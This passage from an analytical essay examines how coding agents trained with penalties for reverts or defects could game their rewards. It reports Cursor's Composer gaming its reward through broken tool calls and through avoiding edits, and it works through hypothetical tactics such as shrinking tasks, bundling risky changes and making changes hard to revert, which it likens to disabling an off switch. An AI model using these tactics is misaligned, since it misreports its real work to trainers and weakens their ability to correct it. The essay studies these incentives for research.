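Discarding an example can have the same effect as giving it a fairly good score. In the usual form of this training, the size and direction of each update depend on the attempt's reward minus a baseline, often the average reward. A discarded attempt therefore has the same effect, on average, as one that scored the baseline. Suppose a success earns +1, a failure earns −1, and Composer succeeds at 70% of its tasks, which makes the baseline 0.4. On a hard task with a 20% chance of success, an honest attempt earns −0.6 on average, while an attempt discarded for a broken tool call counts as 0.4.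 These numbers are illustrative, since Cursor hasn't published its actual rewards or baseline.

The trick would gain an agent much less in simulated training, where the trainer can compare many attempts at the same task. The baseline would then be the average reward for that hard task, which is what an honest attempt earns. In live training, the agent attempts each task only once, so the baseline has to come from other tasks, most of which are easier.

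Cursor fixed the problem by including broken tool calls as negative examples. If a broken call is penalized as much as a failure, an honest attempt with any chance of success has a higher expected reward. But if the penalty for a broken call were only 0.5 in the example above, Composer would still gain by breaking the call whenever its chance of success was below 25%.

Researchers who train reasoning models face a similar choice between discarding answers that exceed the length limit and counting them as failures. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) found that counting them as failures made the model use fewer tokens, and that discarding the overlong ones made its answers shorten more slowly. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) found that discarding overlong answers stabilized training when the limit was short, because penalizing them added a lot of noise. At the longest limit,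 32,000 tokens, penalizing them produced shorter answers and better results. Neither report shows a model exceeding the limit to escape a likely failure, but they show that discarding overlong answers removes a pressure to keep answers short, and that trainers can have sensible reasons to do it.

In the second incident, part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made. Composer began to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous and to avoid editing too eagerly. But according to Jackson and colleagues, a "particular quirk" in the reward meant the incentive to avoid edits never reversed, so the rate of editing would have fallen steeply if Cursor had left the reward unchanged. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilize the behavior.

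With the +1 and −k reward, the incentive does reverse, because editing earns more than asking once the risk is below the threshold. The agent should therefore settle at some stable rate of editing. Cursor hasn't explained why this didn't happen. The reward may have penalized bad edits but given nothing for good ones, in which case asking a question would always score at least as well as editing.

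Another possibility is that questions counted as average, as the discarded tool calls may have done. Suppose Composer makes three equally common kinds of edit, which succeed 90%, 70% and 50% of the time. The average is 70%, so Composer gains by replacing the 50% kind with questions. The average for the remaining edits is then 80%, which puts the 70% kind below average, and soon only the safest edits are left. This is a guess, but it would fit the steep fall that Cursor describes.

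Cursor's account includes a chart of how often Composer edited, but the text gives no figures for the decline and doesn't explain how the new reward works. It also doesn't compare the questions with the edits they replaced, so some of the questions may have saved users from bad changes. Jackson and colleagues write that Composer "figured out" the first trick, but they give no evidence that it planned either one.

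A penalty for reverts would also arrive much later than the users' reactions did. But in both cases the penalty applies only to code the agent writes.

### Why effort goes where the reward is

Economists have a general theory of this problem. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), Holmstrom and Milgrom studied workers who divide their effort among several tasks, only some of which an employer can measure. One of their examples is paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics argue that teachers paid this way will spend more time on the basic skills in the test and less on curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

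Suppose a worker has two tasks and the employer can measure only the first. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the best rate of pay for measured performance is

$$\alpha_1 = \frac{B_1 - B_2\,C_{12}/C_{22}}{1 + r\sigma^2\,(C_{11} - C_{12}^2/C_{22})}$$

Here $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the benefits to the employer of a little more effort on each task. $C_{11}$ and $C_{22}$ describe how quickly effort on each task becomes more costly to the worker, and $C_{12}$ describes how much effort on one task raises the cost of effort on the other. $r$ is the worker's dislike of risk, and $\sigma^2$ is the noise in the measurement. The formula applies when the worker puts some effort into both tasks.

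Suppose the measurement is perfect, so $\sigma^2 = 0$, and let $B_1 = 1$, $B_2 = 2$ and $C_{22} = 1$. If the tasks don't compete for effort, $C_{12}$ is 0 and the best rate is 1. If $C_{12}$ is 0.4, the best rate falls to 0.2. If $C_{12}$ is 0.6, the best rate is −0.2, so the employer shouldn't reward the first task at all, even though it is useful and perfectly measurable.

They use a similar argument to explain why contracts for home remodeling rarely include a penalty for finishing late, even though delays are common and disruptive. A homeowner can easily measure lateness but not courtesy or attention to detail, and a builder who rushes to meet a deadline will neglect both. If the unmeasured qualities are essential, a fixed price is best, even for a builder who doesn't mind risk. Commercial buyers can specify and check quality more easily, and their contracts often include such penalties.

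A reward based on reverts and defects measures whether a coding agent's changes survive, but not whether the agent takes on work that matters. Effort spent on one leaves less for the other, because the agent has a limited number of steps and is sometimes penalized for using them. *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes a penalty that grows with the number of tokens, tool calls and turns in a rollout. The penalty rises more slowly as the rollout gets longer, so that Composer can still think at length about hard tasks.

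The comparison is limited because the model assumes that people enjoy some amount of work and will do it for a fixed wage. A coding agent is motivated only by the habits it learned earlier and whatever else its reward includes. If these give it a strong tendency to finish what users ask for, a modest penalty for reverts might not change its behavior much.

### Surgeons and their report cards

Health care provides evidence of what happens when people are penalized for bad outcomes and can choose their cases. In December 1990, New York State began publishing each hospital's death rate for heart bypass surgery, adjusted for how ill the patients were. It added figures for individual surgeons in 1992, and Pennsylvania began publishing both in November of that year. These report cards could encourage better surgery, but surgeons could also improve their figures by turning away the sickest patients.

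Dranove, Kessler and colleagues tested this in *Is More Information Better?* (2003), using Medicare records of elderly patients from 1987 to 1994. They compared about 970,000 bypass patients with about 1.77 million heart attack patients, because surgeons can turn down a patient for a planned bypass but can't choose who has a heart attack. They then measured how changes over time in New York and Pennsylvania differed from those in other states. They measured illness by how much hospital care a patient had used in the year before admission.

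Between 1990 and 1994, the average prior hospital spending of bypass patients fell by 7.0% in the two states and stayed flat elsewhere. Among heart attack patients, it rose by similar amounts in both groups of states. Surgeons in the two states were therefore operating on healthier patients, even though the population at risk had not become healthier. The share of heart attack patients who had a bypass within a year also rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, with all the increase among healthier patients.

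Outcomes got worse for sicker patients. Among heart attack patients who had been in the hospital the year before, readmissions for heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points from a base of 9.4%, and repeat heart attacks rose by about 0.5 points from 5.5%. The death rate among these patients rose significantly in one version of the analysis but not in the other.

The published measure still improved, with deaths within a year of bypass surgery falling by about one percentage point compared with other states. Earlier studies of New York had found a similar drop and credited the report cards with improving care, but Dranove and colleagues attribute the drop to the choice of healthier patients. An agent's revert rate could improve in the same way while the important bugs in the shop's backlog go unfixed.

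The researchers do not conclude that report cards are always harmful. The data cover at most the first four years, and surgeons might improve their skills over a longer period. One benefit was that more of the severely ill patients went to teaching hospitals, which may have been better equipped to treat them. When the researchers used only three neighboring states for comparison, the increase in hospital costs was no longer statistically significant, but the harm to sicker patients remained.

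Publishing surgeons' results affects both which patients surgeons choose and which surgeons patients choose, so the two effects are also hard to separate. Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores* (2012) raises this problem and argues that report cards lead surgeons to select patients only when the results are public. It cites Dranove and colleagues and a 2012 paper by Chen and Meinecke. Publication matters to surgeons because it affects their reputations. A training reward changes the agent's behavior directly, so it doesn't need to be public to have an effect.

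The agent's incentive to avoid risky work is in one respect stronger than the surgeons', because New York adjusted its figures for the patients' condition, while the reward $R$ makes no adjustment for difficulty. Even with New York's adjustment, surgeons knew things about their patients that the state's data didn't include. Similarly, if a trainer adjusted $R$ for difficulty, an agent that had read the code might know more about the risk than the trainer could infer from the task description.

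### When holding back is right

An agent should sometimes decline or ask first, and training that made it do so more often could be an improvement. Suppose a user asks the agent to "remove old accounts" from the shop's database. The user might mean accounts nobody has used for a year, or accounts from a system the shop no longer runs. If a wrong guess would waste 30 minutes of the user's time and answering a question would take two, the agent should ask whenever the chance of guessing wrong is above about 7%.

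Real requests are often this vague. *Composer 2 Technical Report* compares public benchmarks with CursorBench, a set of tasks from the coding sessions of Cursor's own engineers. The median CursorBench request is 390 characters, but the median solution changes 181 lines, compared with 7 to 10 lines on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Multilingual. An agent asked to make such a large change from such a short request has good reasons to ask questions. Cursor also evaluates how its models handle ambiguous prompts and whether they avoid editing when the user only wanted an answer.

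The question in the database example is useful because the answer determines which accounts the agent deletes. An agent is more likely to be stalling if it asks something it could have looked up in the code, or asks a second question after a clear answer. A rise in questions during training is therefore weak evidence of avoidance unless the questions also become less useful.

Users also limit avoidance, because they usually choose the task. If a developer asks an agent to fix the double-charging bug and it declines, the developer will notice at once and may switch to another agent. Jackson and colleagues argue that this makes gaming harder in live training than on a benchmark, because real users want their work done and are less forgiving. But Composer's users also chose its tasks, and it still learned to put off edits. Users' complaints can correct an agent only if they affect its reward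 or someone at the company acts on them.

An agent that picks its own work from a backlog has much more freedom to avoid risky tasks. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) covers 33,596 pull requests by five coding agents. Maintainers merged 84% of those for documentation, 64% of bug fixes and 55% of performance improvements. All five agents had a higher merge rate for documentation than for performance work, although Claude Code had only three performance pull requests. An agent that earned credit for merges and could choose its tasks would therefore learn to favor documentation, though these figures don't show that the five agents preferred easy work. A penalty for reverts would probably strengthen that tendency, since a documentation change is very unlikely to break the software.

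### Doing less of the task

An agent that can't refuse a task can still do less of it. Suppose the payment fix has three parts, each with an independent 5% risk of causing a revert. If the agent does all three, the risk is 14.3%, and with $k = 9$ its expected reward is −0.43. If it does only one part and the team merges the result, its expected reward is +0.5. Giving only one credit per task would stop the agent from gaining reward by splitting the work into several pull requests, but it could still gain by doing less if nobody checks how much of the task it finished. The agent could describe the other two parts as future work, and a busy reviewer may well accept that.

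The agent can also avoid risk by choosing a smaller repair. Suppose the order page crashes when a customer's address is missing. The agent could add a line that skips the missing address, with a 2% risk of a revert. Or it could find out why the import program is losing addresses and fix the cause, with a 15% risk. The first repair earns 0.8 and the second −0.5. Both stop the crash, so the user may close the bug report after either one, but after the first the shop keeps losing addresses.

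This habit is hard to identify because small patches are usually good. Ehsani and colleagues found that unmerged pull requests tended to change more lines and more files, and one maintainer rejected a change because there was too much to review. Cursor also rewards Composer for succinct code. A reviewer has to know what the larger repair would have achieved to tell a well-judged small patch from an evasive one, and finding that out often takes as much work as writing the repair.

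Code completion offers a mild precedent for a metric that favors easy work. According to *The road to better completions*, GitHub originally optimized its Copilot assistant for the highest possible acceptance rate. It later realized that this could favor large numbers of short, simple suggestions, so it also began to measure how much of the accepted text users kept. An early version trained with reinforcement learning had the opposite fault and produced long completions with too many comments. GitHub gives no figures for either problem, and neither involved reverts.

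An agent could probably avoid the most work unnoticed in old code. Suppose the shop uses an outdated payment library with a known security flaw, and upgrading it carries a 20% risk of a revert. An agent with a related task could work around the library instead of upgrading it. If an attacker exploits the flaw a year later, defect attribution might find the commit that first added the library, but it can't count the skipped upgrade against the agent. An agent could also copy an old function and modify the copy, because changing the original might break something else. The shop then has two versions to maintain, and any bug in the original is still attributed to whoever wrote it.

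Cursor could tell that Composer was avoiding risky work because its rate of edits fell. An agent that narrows its tasks or works around old code keeps editing and merging as often as before, so its edit rate would look normal.

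## Can a change escape a revert because undoing it costs too much?

Yes, because teams often fix a faulty change with further edits when that takes less work than reverting it, and some changes become hard to undo within days. An agent could therefore lower its revert rate by making changes that are hard to undo, such as deleting data that the old code needs. Project policies show that the work involved affects whether teams revert, but the idea that training would teach an agent to exploit this is an inference. There appears to be no published case of a coding agent making a change hard to undo to escape a revert, although a thorough search might find one.

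### How a team chooses

Let $U$ be the cost of undoing a change, $F$ the cost of repairing it, and $H$ the extra harm the fault does if users have to wait for the repair instead of the revert. A team that wants to keep its costs down reverts when

$$U < F + H$$

Suppose the agent's discount code gives some customers the wrong total. On day one, a developer can revert the change in one hour or repair it in six, and the longer wait for a repair would do harm equal to about two more hours of work. The team reverts, since one hour is less than eight. If the team instead faces this choice three weeks later, a dozen other commits depend on the discount code, and a revert would take 15 hours because somebody would have to rework them all. A repair would still take six hours and would now reach users sooner than a revert, so the team repairs the code, and no revert appears in the version history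 even though the fault is just as bad.

If the team still wants the feature, the model slightly overstates the case for reverting. *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* (2026) points out that a revert restores a working build but doesn't fix the underlying change. The repair is needed either way, so $F$ appears on both sides and a revert is worthwhile only when $U < H$. The repair can also get harder with time as other people change the code around the bug, which Apache Unomi's *Post-commit policies details* gives as a reason to revert quickly. The difficulty of reverting will often grow faster, though, because a repair may touch one faulty line while a revert has to remove the whole change.

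Some projects have written policies that resemble this model. Under the *Revert and Regression Policy* of Oppia, an open-source education project, the team either reverts a change or fixes it, depending on which will repair the main branch first, and may pursue both at once. Mozilla's *Tree Rules/Integration* is stricter. Staff remove a breaking change right away, but they may accept a quick follow-up fix to avoid the overhead of removing and resubmitting the change.

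Other projects strongly prefer reverts. LLVM, which develops compiler tools, encourages developers to revert first and investigate afterwards, and Chromium has similar guidance. *Reliable releases and rollbacks* (Hilton, 2017) explains that Google also prefers reverts because hurried repairs have often failed to fix the fault or made things worse. In *Fix-forward and rollback commit stances* (2023), Glazkov, who worked on Chromium, thinks the choice also depends on trust, and that small, close teams can fix forward together while large projects with many contributors do better with reverts. The same faulty change could therefore incur a revert penalty in one project but not in another.

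Even projects that prefer reverts become more cautious about reverting a change as it ages. LLVM's policy lets anyone revert a two-hour-old change without discussing it first, but not a two-year-old one, and the cutoff is roughly a handful of days. A fault that causes quiet failures or is rarely triggered could therefore help an agent avoid a revert in two ways. It takes longer to find, and by the time someone finds it, reverting the change may take too much work.

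Developers do sometimes revert old changes. *Impact of Tool Support in Patch Construction* (2018) compared three kinds of Linux patch and found median delays before a revert of 20, 60 and 250 days. Developers reverted 2.81% of the patches in the group with the 60-day median. The delays cover only reverted patches, so they don't show how often developers chose to repair an old change instead.

Automation makes early reverts easier. Google runs many tests only after changes have merged, and when a test starts failing, a program searches recent changes for the culprit. *SafeRevert* (Henderson, Kondareddy and colleagues, 2024) studied when Google could revert the culprit automatically. The search identified the right change for 99.54% of test failures, but only 77.37% of the changes it identified were true culprits. The percentages differ because one broken change can fail many tests and so account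 for many of the correct results, while wrongly identified changes tend to have only a few failures attributed to them.

SafeRevert therefore adds a model that estimates whether the suspected change is the true culprit. In about two weeks of validation data, it selected 55.7% of the true culprits for a revert, and 0.5% of its reverts would have removed changes that were not at fault. Google's existing rule, which requires failures in at least ten tests to be traced to the same change, selected 26.3% of the true culprits.

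This system considers a change "safe" to revert if it is more than 99% likely to be the culprit. Such a change could still be hard to undo, and none of the model's inputs measures how much later code depends on it. The system works best on faults that break tests soon after a merge, before much has been built on the change. An agent would escape it by causing faults that no test detects, or by working on code whose owners have opted out. Developers of Google's core libraries opted out of earlier automatic systems because wrong reverts took up too much of their time.

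### What makes a change hard to undo

Everything that raises the cost of a revert also occurs in good work, which makes gaming hard to recognize from a single change.

Lost data is probably the strongest barrier to a revert. Suppose the shop's database lists each discount on an order separately, and the agent's change replaces those entries with a single total. A revert brings back the old code, but not the entries it needs. According to Amazon's *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments*, the most common reason software can't return to an earlier version is a change of protocol, which covers how programs store data and communicate. For example, if a new version starts compressing its files, the old version can't read them.

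A very small edit can cause this problem. In one of Amazon's examples, two servers send each other a signal every five seconds to show that they are running. If an update lengthens the interval to ten seconds, a server on the old version will treat the updated one as failed and close the connection.

Careful engineers make such changes in stages. Hilton recommends first releasing a version that can handle both the old and new database layouts, then changing the layout, and only then releasing the feature that needs it. An agent that does everything at once writes less code and makes the change harder to undo. The migration itself would be weak evidence of gaming, and immediately deleting old data that could safely have stayed for another month would be somewhat stronger evidence.

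A change to a public interface, the part of a program that other programs rely on, can also be hard to undo. If the agent makes the shop's price service return cents instead of euros, the mobile app and the warehouse system have to be updated to match. After that, a revert would make all their prices wrong by a factor of 100. New features often need interface changes, but an agent can usually keep the old interface working alongside the new one for a while.

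Other developers can also make a change hard to undo by building on it, as in the 15-hour example. They build the most on useful code, so this difficulty is often a sign of success. Good practice can also make changes hard to undo. LLVM asks developers to deliver large features as a series of small changes, and warns that reverting one of them can make things worse. An agent with continuing access to the project could make its own change hard to undo by adding commits that depend on it.

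A change is also harder to undo if later commits have altered the same lines, because the version-control system can't revert it automatically and a developer has to work out what the code should now look like. Larger changes are more likely to have such conflicts. Suppose each file in a change has an independent 1% chance per day that somebody edits the same lines. After a week, a one-file change has a 7% chance of a conflict and a 20-file change has a 76% chance. Some good changes, such as renaming a function used throughout the program, have to touch 20 files, but it would be harder to justify combining a risky edit with reformatting 19 unrelated files.

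An agent can also bundle a doubtful change with something the team wants. Suppose one pull request stops the checkout from charging customers twice and also redesigns the address form, which now rejects some foreign addresses. A revert would bring back the double charges, so the team will probably fix the form instead. Bundling protects the change from the day it merges, while dependent code and conflicting edits only protect it later, as they build up.

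Bundling is common in ordinary work too. Tangled commits, which mix unrelated changes, can also make defect attribution less accurate. Google's *Small CLs*, a guide for its developers, recommends keeping a bug fix separate from changes that move or rename code, but allows small cleanups in the same change. A trainer would have more reason to suspect gaming if the agent bundled its riskiest edits more often than its safe ones, and if that difference grew as training on the penalty continued.

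### How much the agent would gain

Making changes harder to undo may not improve an agent's reward, because larger changes leave more room for mistakes. Suppose 10% of an agent's small changes contain a defect that somebody finds, and the team reverts 80% of those, for a revert rate of 8%. If the agent bundles its work into larger changes, 20% contain such a defect, but the team reverts only 30% of those, for a revert rate of 6%. Under a reward based on reverts alone, bundling would score better, even though it doubles the share of defective changes. If the team reverted half of the defective bundles, the rate would be 10%, and small changes would score better. These figures are invented, so they don't show whether bundling would raise or lower a real reward.

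A penalty for traced defects reduces the gain from escaping a revert, because it still applies when the team repairs the fault instead. With both weights in $R$ set to 2, a merged change that incurs only the revert penalty scores −1. If the team repairs the fault and traces it to the agent's commit, the change also scores −1, so the agent gains nothing. If tracing succeeds only 60% of the time, then on average a repaired change scores 1 − 2 × 0.6 = −0.2 and the agent gains 0.8.

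The agent again gains from avoiding a revert if the trainer counts one fault twice. A revert identifies the faulty commit, so the trainer might record a traced defect as well as the revert, and the reverted change would then earn −3. The agent would earn 2 more if the team fixed the fault with a new commit instead, even if the trainer traced every defect correctly.

How reliably the defect penalty catches a faulty change that was never reverted depends on how well the project records which change caused each defect. The Linux kernel's *Handling regressions* tells developers to add a "Fixes" tag when they repair a regression, which would let a trainer trace the fault to its source without guessing. But Pebblebed's analysis of the kernel's history found that most fix commits lack a proper tag.

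Reverts usually identify the commit they undo, so *ReDef* (2025) used them to build a collection of defective changes. Filtering reduced the collection from 6,257 changes to 3,164, mostly by removing changes whose developers hadn't clearly explained the revert. A revert is therefore good evidence of which change the team removed, but weaker evidence that the change was faulty.

Database changes can escape both the revert penalty and the defect penalty. If the agent's migration calculates the wrong totals, the team will often correct them with a second migration instead of reverting the first, because the first has already run. That fix may only add lines, and SZZ can't trace a fix that doesn't remove any. The tracing tools based on language models would be more likely to link it to the original migration.

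A team may also decide to leave a fault in place. Under Oppia's *Revert and Regression Policy*, the project's leads can accept a minor fault permanently if it affects only developers. The broken behavior then becomes the intended behavior, and the project treats any later repair as a new feature. The agent that caused the fault would probably receive full credit.

### Theories of irreversible actions and interruption

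Reinforcement-learning researchers have studied how to stop agents from doing irreversible damage, mostly in small simulated worlds. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the agent's reward when its actions put other states of the world out of reach. The penalty is proportional to

$$d(s; s') = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{S}} \max\big(\rho(s'; x) - \rho(s; x),\, 0\big)$$

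Here $s$ is the current state, $s'$ is a baseline state, and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of all possible states. The function $\rho(s; x)$ measures how easily the agent can get from $s$ to $x$, on a scale from 0 to 1. Deleting the discounts on every order puts more states out of reach than deleting those on one order, so the agent receives a larger penalty. A simpler measure based only on whether the agent can return to the baseline would penalize both deletions equally.

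The choice of baseline can also create bad incentives. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent gains by preventing other people from making irreversible changes. If the baseline is the state that would exist had the agent never acted, the agent may complete its task, collect the reward and then undo its work. In the shop, the agent could stop the double charges and later bring them back. Krakovna and colleagues avoid both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that step.

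Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, instead penalize changes in the agent's ability to pursue other goals:

$$\text{Penalty}(s, a) = \sum_i \big|Q_i(s, a) - Q_i(s, \varnothing)\big|$$

$Q_i(s, a)$ is the total reward for goal $i$ that the agent could still collect after taking action $a$, and $\varnothing$ means doing nothing. In small grid worlds, as few as five randomly generated goals were enough to discourage harmful side effects. But a version that learned by trial and error failed a test of whether it would let itself be shut down. Its penalty compared outcomes only one step ahead, while most of the effect of disabling the off switch came later. The same problem arises with code, because a change that is easy to undo on the day it merges can become very hard to undo as others build on it.

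*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) develops this approach further by adjusting the strength of the penalty while the agent operates, which gives a guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. A reward that penalizes only reverts has nearly the opposite effect, because the agent loses reward when the team corrects its work but not for making the correction difficult.

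*Safely Interruptible Agents*, by Orseau and Armstrong, examines how agents learn to avoid correction. In its example, a robot earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes in a warehouse and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. But half the time it rains, and a person has to shut the robot down and carry it indoors, so it earns 0. Going outside therefore earns only 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay inside. This closely resembles an agent that declines risky work. Making a change hard to revert is more like disabling the off switch, which the paper also discusses.

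Their solution is for the agent to learn as though nobody would ever interrupt it again. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, already does this under certain conditions, because it values an action by the best action that could follow, even if an interruption forces a different one. In *Interruptibility*, Yudkowsky (2017) describes a related approach, in which the agent updates after an interruption as if it had received the reward it expected.

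Neither approach would work well for reverts. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the reward already describes the task correctly and that interruptions are outside disturbances. But a revert is part of the trainer's evidence that the code was bad, and an agent that learned to ignore reverts would lose that evidence. Removing reverted changes from the training data would also be risky. Orseau and Armstrong warn that removing interrupted attempts can introduce a bias, and Composer benefited in a similar way when Cursor discarded its broken tool calls.

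The comparison with an off switch also depends on what the agent can observe. The robot experiences each shutdown, but an agent that only writes patches finishes before the merge and may never see what happens next, so it can't see a revert coming and try to prevent it. Training could still strengthen a habit such as bundling, because that requires only a record of which changes were penalized.

An agent that maintains a project for months has more opportunities to keep its changes from being reverted. It can read about past reverts in the version history, build new features on a change that people have started to question, or argue against the pull request that would undo it.

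## What do the records of merged agent code show?

Merged agent code has lasted about as long as human code, but it has probably needed somewhat more bug fixes. If someone later trains an agent with a penalty for reverts or defects, these records provide a baseline for judging it. They can't show whether an agent would game such a penalty, because no developer has disclosed training any of these agents with one.

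Most of the studies draw on AIDev, a public dataset of 932,791 pull requests that five coding agents opened on GitHub up to August 1, 2025. The agents are OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code, all in versions now more than a year old.

### Reverts and follow-up fixes

In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) counted reverts within 90 days of each merge. Teams reverted 6.1% of Codex's changes, 14.5% of Devin's and 11.5% of the changes people wrote. The other three agents had rates between 10.5% and 12.5%, too close to the human rate to distinguish from it.

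To find reverts, Kraishan listed the later commits to the file that each pull request changed most and flagged any whose message looked like a revert. Kraishan acknowledges that this method misses code that a team quietly rewrites. It also misses reverts with uninformative messages.

The method can also count reverts unrelated to the pull request, since Kraishan doesn't describe any check that the flagged commit undid the pull request's own change. Suppose 1% of all commits to a project are reverts. A file with 100 later commits then has a 63% chance of receiving at least one revert, while a file with five has a 5% chance. A reward built this way would teach an agent to avoid frequently changed files, because edits there would be penalized more often even if the code was good.

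File activity doesn't seem to explain Codex's low rate, because the files it edited received slightly more later commits than those edited by people. The choice of projects might explain some of it. The human pull requests come from 810 repositories, which account for only 9,750 of the 33,596 agent pull requests. Codex's rate covers 17,756 merged changes, so at least 45% of them come from projects with no human changes in the comparison. Some of those projects may rarely revert anything.

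Reverts can also result from redesign or other routine maintenance, so *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) did not use them as a main outcome.

*Who Finishes the Job?* instead looked for possible repairs, which it defined as later pull requests that were labeled as fixes, edited at least one of the same files and merged within 30 days. Such a candidate followed 22.9% of the agents' merged changes. A language model, which the researchers checked against human judgments, then decided whether each candidate repaired the earlier change. It verified a fix for 4.5% of the agents' changes, so about four in five of the changes with a candidate had no verified fix. A trainer who penalized an agent for every later fix to the same file would therefore mostly be penalizing it for bugs it didn't cause.

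The two studies rank the agents very differently:

| Agent | Reverted within 90 days (Kraishan) | Verified fix within 30 days (*Who Finishes the Job?*) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 6.1% | 5.5% |
| Cursor | 11.4% | 5.2% |
| Devin | 14.5% | 3.7% |
| GitHub Copilot | 12.5% | 3.5% |
| Claude Code | 10.5% | 3.2% |

Codex has the lowest revert rate and the highest fix rate. The fix rates for Cursor and Claude Code are less certain because they cover only 153 and 63 changes, compared with at least 721 for each of the other three agents. Codex may rank differently on the two measures because teams tend to repair its faulty changes with later ones instead of reverting them, or because the studies used different projects. *Who Finishes the Job?* required projects to have at least 500 GitHub stars (a rough measure of popularity), while Kraishan required only 100. Whatever the reason, a penalty for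 reverts would have favored Codex, and a penalty for follow-up fixes would have counted against it.

*Who Finishes the Job?* also compared changes by agents and people over the same period. Verified fixes followed 3.68% of the agents' changes and 2.34% of the people's. Within the same repositories, the odds that a change was followed by a verified fix were 1.62 times as high for agents (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39).

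### How long the code lasts

Other studies follow individual lines of code until somebody changes or deletes them. They usually report a *hazard ratio*, which compares how quickly this happens in two groups of lines. Suppose that on a given day developers change or delete 10 of every 10,000 human-written lines that are still untouched, and 8 of every 10,000 such agent-written lines. The hazard ratio for agent code is 0.8. A ratio below 1 means that agent code lasts longer than human code.

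Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, followed code in 182 repositories from May 2025 to May 2026. They found no clear difference between agent and human code within the same repositories (the hazard ratio for agent code was 1.11, with an interval of 0.85 to 1.45). Overall, 75.8% of agent lines survived, compared with 65.6% of human lines, but agent lines were newer on average, so developers had had less time to change them.

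*Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) also compared code within repositories, using AIDev, and reported a ratio of 0.83, which means that agent code lasted longer. That ratio gives every pull request equal weight. When every line had equal weight instead, the ratio was 0.91 and no longer statistically significant.

Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, then tested how much such choices matter. They started with the same 854,139 lines, which 2,802 merged pull requests had added to 215 repositories. They ran 88 analyses, using different combinations of methods for tracking lines, grouping them and defining a change. Of these, 44 covered Devin and 44 covered the other four agents together. Half of the analyses compared agent code with human code from all the repositories, and the other half compared it only with human code from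 the same repository.

The conclusion about Devin depends mostly on how the analysis calculates uncertainty. Suppose a team reformats 5,000 lines of Devin's code in one commit. An analysis that treats lines as independent counts this as 5,000 pieces of evidence that Devin's code doesn't last, even though the team made only one decision. *Clustering* the standard errors by repository accounts for the tendency of lines in the same project to change together, so the uncertainty depends mainly on the number of projects.

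In one comparison across repositories, Devin's hazard ratio was 0.90. With clustering by repository, the interval was 0.43 to 1.89, which is compatible with Devin's code lasting a much longer or much shorter time than human code. Treating lines as independent narrowed the interval to 0.88 to 0.91, which made the evidence that Devin's code lasts longer look firmer than it was.

Clustering by repository also changed the results of the 22 cross-repository analyses of Devin. When lines of code were treated as independent, 15 analyses found that developers changed Devin's code sooner and 5 found that it lasted longer. When lines were clustered by repository, only 3 found that developers changed it sooner. Rahman and colleagues got similar numbers of such findings by chance when they randomly shuffled which pull requests belonged to which group.

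None of the 22 comparisons within repositories found a difference between Devin's code and human code. But only 31 repositories contained both, so these comparisons could reliably detect only differences of about threefold or more. They don't show that Devin's code lasts as long as human code.

A single pull request also had a large effect on Devin's results. It added 36,537 lines, 41.7% of Devin's lines in the main analysis, and developers later changed only 4.8% of those lines. Devin's cross-repository ratio is 0.90 if every line counts equally, 1.19 if every pull request does, and 1.56 if every block of consecutive lines does. A trainer designing a reward would also have to choose what to count equally. If the reward measured the share of lines that survive, an agent could make up for many short-lived changes with one enormous addition that nobody touches.

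Some tracking methods identify a line by its position in the file, so they wrongly record a change whenever someone inserts code above it. When the researchers checked a sample by hand, only 35.9% of the changes one such method reported were real, compared with 98.7% for a method that follows each line as it moves. A trainer using the position-based method would often penalize an agent for code that was still intact.

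The results for the other four agents were more consistent. The estimate favored agent code in 42 of 44 analyses, and the difference remained significant in 24 of them after clustering by repository. Most of this comes from Copilot, whose code had a ratio of 0.65 within repositories.

Copilot's merged code may last longer partly because reviewers reject so much of the rest. Ehsani and colleagues found that maintainers merged 43% of Copilot's pull requests, compared with 83% of Codex's. In Kraishan's data, Copilot's pull requests also received an average of 3.6 human reviews, the most of any agent. But maintainers sometimes reject pull requests for reasons other than the quality of the code. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), which draws on a manual inspection of 717 pull requests, concluded that merge outcomes reflect both an agent's ability and each project's way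 of working.

### Does agent code need more bug fixes?

Developers change code to add features or tidy it as well as to fix bugs, so code from two groups can last equally long even if one group's code has more bugs. Xia and Miller therefore separated changes by purpose. Agent lines received corrective changes, which are mostly bug fixes, at 1.49 times the rate of human lines (interval 1.05 to 2.12). After 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agent lines and 2.7% of human lines. The estimated ratio for reverts was 1.42, but its interval of 0.57 to 3.54 is wide enough to be consistent with Kraishan's results for every agent except Codex.

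Rahman and colleagues ran a similar analysis on their own data, and the result depended on how they identified bug fixes. When they relied mainly on keywords in commit messages, agent code received bug fixes at 0.68 times the rate for human code. When they used labels from language models, the ratio was 1.37. Neither result was statistically significant.

Keyword rules can easily mislabel commits. One commit titled "fix: update PHP SDK code style to fix failing workflow" restyled 128 lines of Devin's code. The keyword rules label it a bug fix, so a reward based on them would treat Devin's formatting as a defect. The language models' labels agreed with human labels about as well as two people's labels agreed with each other, and the keyword rules' labels agreed much less.

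After Rahman and colleagues corrected for the models' errors, about 24% of the commits that changed code were bug fixes, whether the code came from Devin, the other agents or people. This doesn't support Xia and Miller, but it doesn't directly contradict them either, because they reported a rate per line rather than a share of commits.

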